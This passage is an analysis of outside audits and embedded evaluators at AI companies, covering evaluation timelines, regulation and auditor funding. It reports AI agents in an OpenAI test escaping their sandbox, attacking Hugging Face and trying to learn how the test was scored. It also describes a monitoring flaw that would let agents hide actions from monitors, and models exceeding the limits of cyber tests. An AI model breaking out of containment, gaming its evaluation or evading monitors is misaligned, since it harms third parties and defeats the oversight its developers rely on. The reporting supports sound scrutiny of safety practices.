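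Outside testers also get little time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) gives the example of SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology. OpenAI agreed to give it five business days with GPT-6 Astra before the release, and it got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions under which evaluators work, an evaluation often takes 20 business days or more.

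### An audit after an incident

Tests before release also miss harm that a model does while it is still inside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents in what was supposed to be an isolated environment. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to its technical report, OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

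OpenAI then invited an outside investigation by two employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and a researcher from another nonprofit, Redwood Research. METR said it took no payment from OpenAI for the work (CNBC, 2026). In August, METR reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board they were not supposed to have, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

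The investigators had access to a great deal of material but little time to read it. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Three people reading eight hours a day, at a minute per message, would have read about 12% of the messages in that time. The investigators therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' results were often wrong or overconfident, or left out key details.

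The investigation focused on how the agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated. This helps explain the breach, but an audit of the company would also have to establish whether staff followed its safety procedures and whether managers ignored warnings.

An incident also determines which cases get attention. In November, California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, claims the breach was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". If he is right, even a thorough investigation of the most famous incident would not explain the other 79.

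### Evaluators inside OpenAI

An auditor who works inside a company can look for problems that have not yet become public. Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors.

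This is some of the best evidence that outside audits of AI companies can work, since two people found serious faults in three weeks. But while OpenAI received a 61-page report, METR and Redwood published only a broad summary and could not reveal on their own what OpenAI had removed from it. OpenAI said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting the safeguards it was using, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

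In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | What it will examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
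| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Only agreed models, periods and claims |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | No published results on models used only inside OpenAI |

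METR may also assess OpenAI's monitoring again, but METR and OpenAI had not yet agreed on the scope. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is examining, but a finding of no problems would apply only to that run.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. Transluce, a nonprofit, takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI must approve each team member and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce's staff can read the models' raw chains of thought and many records from earlier training and tests. They were due to start in early December and stay six weeks, so their report will not appear before 2027.

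Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, in which six Apollo researchers work inside OpenAI for four months. They can examine relevant code, training data and intermediate versions of models. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons such as security or intellectual property, although Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed not to hide data merely because they were unfavourable. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can suggest names.

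Apollo can publish what it learns from a conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. Transluce can also report which requests for access OpenAI declined. These rights discourage refusals, because readers who learn of one can draw their own conclusions. A company that can refuse in secret loses nothing by hiding a bad result. METR and Redwood lacked such a right when OpenAI edited their summary in October.

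The agreements set no penalty for a bad finding. Transluce's unedited report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has some power to act on it. Committee member Zico Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally requested a delay in releasing models, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). A published finding could also damage the company's reputation or help someone who is suing it.

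### Does this amount to employee-like access?

Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thought only two of the four assessors were really allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list.

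In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but made a more basic criticism, noting that none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Three of the projects mostly study models or the tools for testing and monitoring them, and Goodfire's resembles technical help for OpenAI's researchers. All four may make OpenAI's models safer, but a company that knows in advance what the assessors will examine has little extra reason to take care over anything else.

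Anthropic's arrangement offers broader access but has a more obvious conflict of interest. In September, Anthropic announced that it would embed staff from Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, to test its safeguards and check whether its models behave in line with human values. The staff will have employee-like access, according to NPR. Anthropic pays Accenture for this work, and another part of Anthropic works with Accenture to promote its AI tools to businesses.

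The accounting firm Arthur Andersen was in a similar position with Enron. It audited the energy company's accounts while earning millions from it in consulting fees, and it failed to stop the fraud that destroyed Enron. Nothing published so far suggests that Accenture's evaluators have softened a finding. Anthropic acknowledges that the funding arrangement is unsettled and thinks the money should eventually come from a common pool or from governments. It was also discussing smaller trials with METR and other nonprofits, which the nonprofits would fund themselves.

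### Employees as the people who complain

Members of the public cannot complain that an AI company skipped a safety test, because they will not hear about it. The company's employees may know, so they are the closest equivalent to the clients who complain about officials.

An employee who speaks to an evaluator has much more to lose than a dissatisfied customer who complains. Suppose her job and unpaid company shares are worth $2 million to her. If she thinks that speaking carries a 5% risk of dismissal, her expected loss is $100,000. She might accept that to prevent a catastrophe, but probably not to report that a test was somewhat careless.

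In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who had worked on safety. A spokesperson said the three had violated company policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the technical contact for two of the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face breach. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and that this fear would let OpenAI cut corners on safety. OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising their contracts.

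The public statements do not show who is right. A company has legitimate secrets, and employees who leak them may deserve dismissal even if they mean well. But if other employees conclude that talking to evaluators is dangerous, the company has discouraged complaints, whether it intended to or not. After the November announcement, all three criticised the new agreements for making it easy to hide problems, and Korbak accused OpenAI of quietly abandoning Altman's promise.

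Existing law protects only some of these conversations. Since 2026, California's SB 53, which Longterm Wiki describes as the first American state law aimed specifically at the safety of the most advanced AI models, has protected whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. The law does not list private evaluators among these recipients, so an employee who reports a problem to METR may have less protection than one who reports it to the attorney general.

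### Rules for outside audits

In the United States, most outside audits of AI companies are still voluntary. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. They promised to monitor their systems' abilities and behaviour and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Nobody can enforce the accord in court, though Donald Trump called it "morally binding". Each company can choose its own auditor and negotiate the auditor's access and the terms of publication, as OpenAI did in November. OpenAI has said that the resulting agreements also support its commitments under the accord.

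Illinois will go further with SB 315, which requires annual independent audits from 2028. An annual schedule makes it certain that an audit will happen, but it also lets the company time its good behaviour to the audit. Puerto Rico's mayors appear to have done this when they knew the audit timetable. Auditors can reduce the problem by examining a random sample of the past year's decisions.

California has focused on the auditors. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. The framework is based on an idea from the policy nonprofit Fathom, which proposed that the government license private organisations to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July, includes a similar provision.

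Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that without government oversight, auditors will depend on large AI companies for revenue and start approving whatever they are shown. A licensed auditor could lose its licence for doing so. But Fathom also proposes a market, and companies that can choose among licensed auditors may still look for the most lenient one. The state would then have to recheck some of the auditors' work.

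The European Union has the strongest powers. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand information from the developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can ask for access to the source code. Because the Commission appoints the experts, they do not have to please the developer to get their next job. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can order a developer to withdraw a model from the market. Confidentiality rules limit what the public learns.

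Developers may also commission outside assessments under a code of practice that accompanies the Act. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain that the code is voluntary. They argue that the Act relies too much on the industry to regulate itself, and that governments struggle to provide the necessary expertise and money. They also think occasional checks are a poor way to oversee AI agents that act on their own over long periods.

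The effort condition shows how much these differences matter. Suppose that proper care costs a company $200 million a year, mostly because it delays releases, and that an audit exposes carelessness half the time and never condemns a careful company. If the company is certain to be audited every year, the penalty has to be at least $400 million. The EU's maximum fine for a company with a turnover of $20 billion is $600 million, which is enough. But if the company expects an audit only one year in four, the penalty has to be at least $1.6 billion. The largest fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and the White House accord has no fines.

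A ban on selling the model could cost a company more than a fine, but regulators may hesitate to ban a product that millions of people use.

### What outside audits can miss

Sceptics doubt that auditors can measure safety well enough for any penalty to work. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, thinks evaluations are becoming less accurate as AI systems grow more complex. This objection is stronger against model tests than against audits of company practices, because an auditor can establish that a company switched off a monitor or ignored a test result even if nobody can calculate how much risk that created.

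Testing can also cause harm. In August, OpenAI (2026) reported that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which models went beyond the intended boundaries of cybersecurity tests. Some of these tests lower a model's safeguards to measure its full abilities, so testers need secure facilities as well as expertise.

A clean audit may also make the company less careful. Suppose 10% of new models have a serious fault and the company's own checks catch 60% of these, so it releases 4% of its models with a fault. An outside auditor who catches half of the remaining faults reduces this to 2%. But if the company relies on the auditor and its own checks catch only 20% of faults, the share returns to 4%. Requiring auditors to examine the company's own checks, as Transluce is doing, makes this less likely.

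There are also too few auditors. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. If six people are enough to study Apollo's questions at one company, covering all six companies that signed the accord would take 36 people working all year, and those questions cover only one kind of danger. Money is beginning to arrive, but training experienced auditors will take longer. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024.

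Outside audits can still be useful despite these objections. METR and Redwood found real faults, and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the company worked with government testers to make its systems more secure. But the objections are good reasons to check how many faults auditors miss, for instance by planting some, and to avoid treating a clean report as proof of safety.

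### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

Paying auditors from a common fund could make them less dependent on their clients. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose that each leading AI company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and use it to select and pay the assessors. Five companies would provide $50 million to $250 million, enough to support several organisations of METR's size.

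Koivula and Tlaie also want the fund to rotate assessors after a set period and to give them a protected way to report interference. Assessors can have other reasons to be lenient, such as owning shares in the company or hoping to work there. Rotation makes a friendly relationship less valuable, although each new assessor has to learn how the company works.

The fund could go further and assign assessors at random, as the researchers did in Gujarat. Auditors there could measure the same pollutants at any plant. AI evaluators are more specialised, so the fund would have to choose at random from those with the right skills, and in some fields there may be only one or two. Companies also fear that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. Random assignment would increase that risk by sending the same people to competing companies, unless they had to wait before moving from one to the next.

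Auditors paid from a common fund still depend on AI companies for access, and a company that dislikes a report can decline to invite the auditor back. METR does not take payment from AI companies for its work, but it has acknowledged that free use of their products and the chance to study unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

A voluntary fund has a similar weakness, since companies could stop contributing if its assessors became too critical. Legislators could make contributions compulsory and give the assessors a right of access that companies cannot withdraw. The fund could then pay a second team to repeat part of each audit without telling the first team which part.
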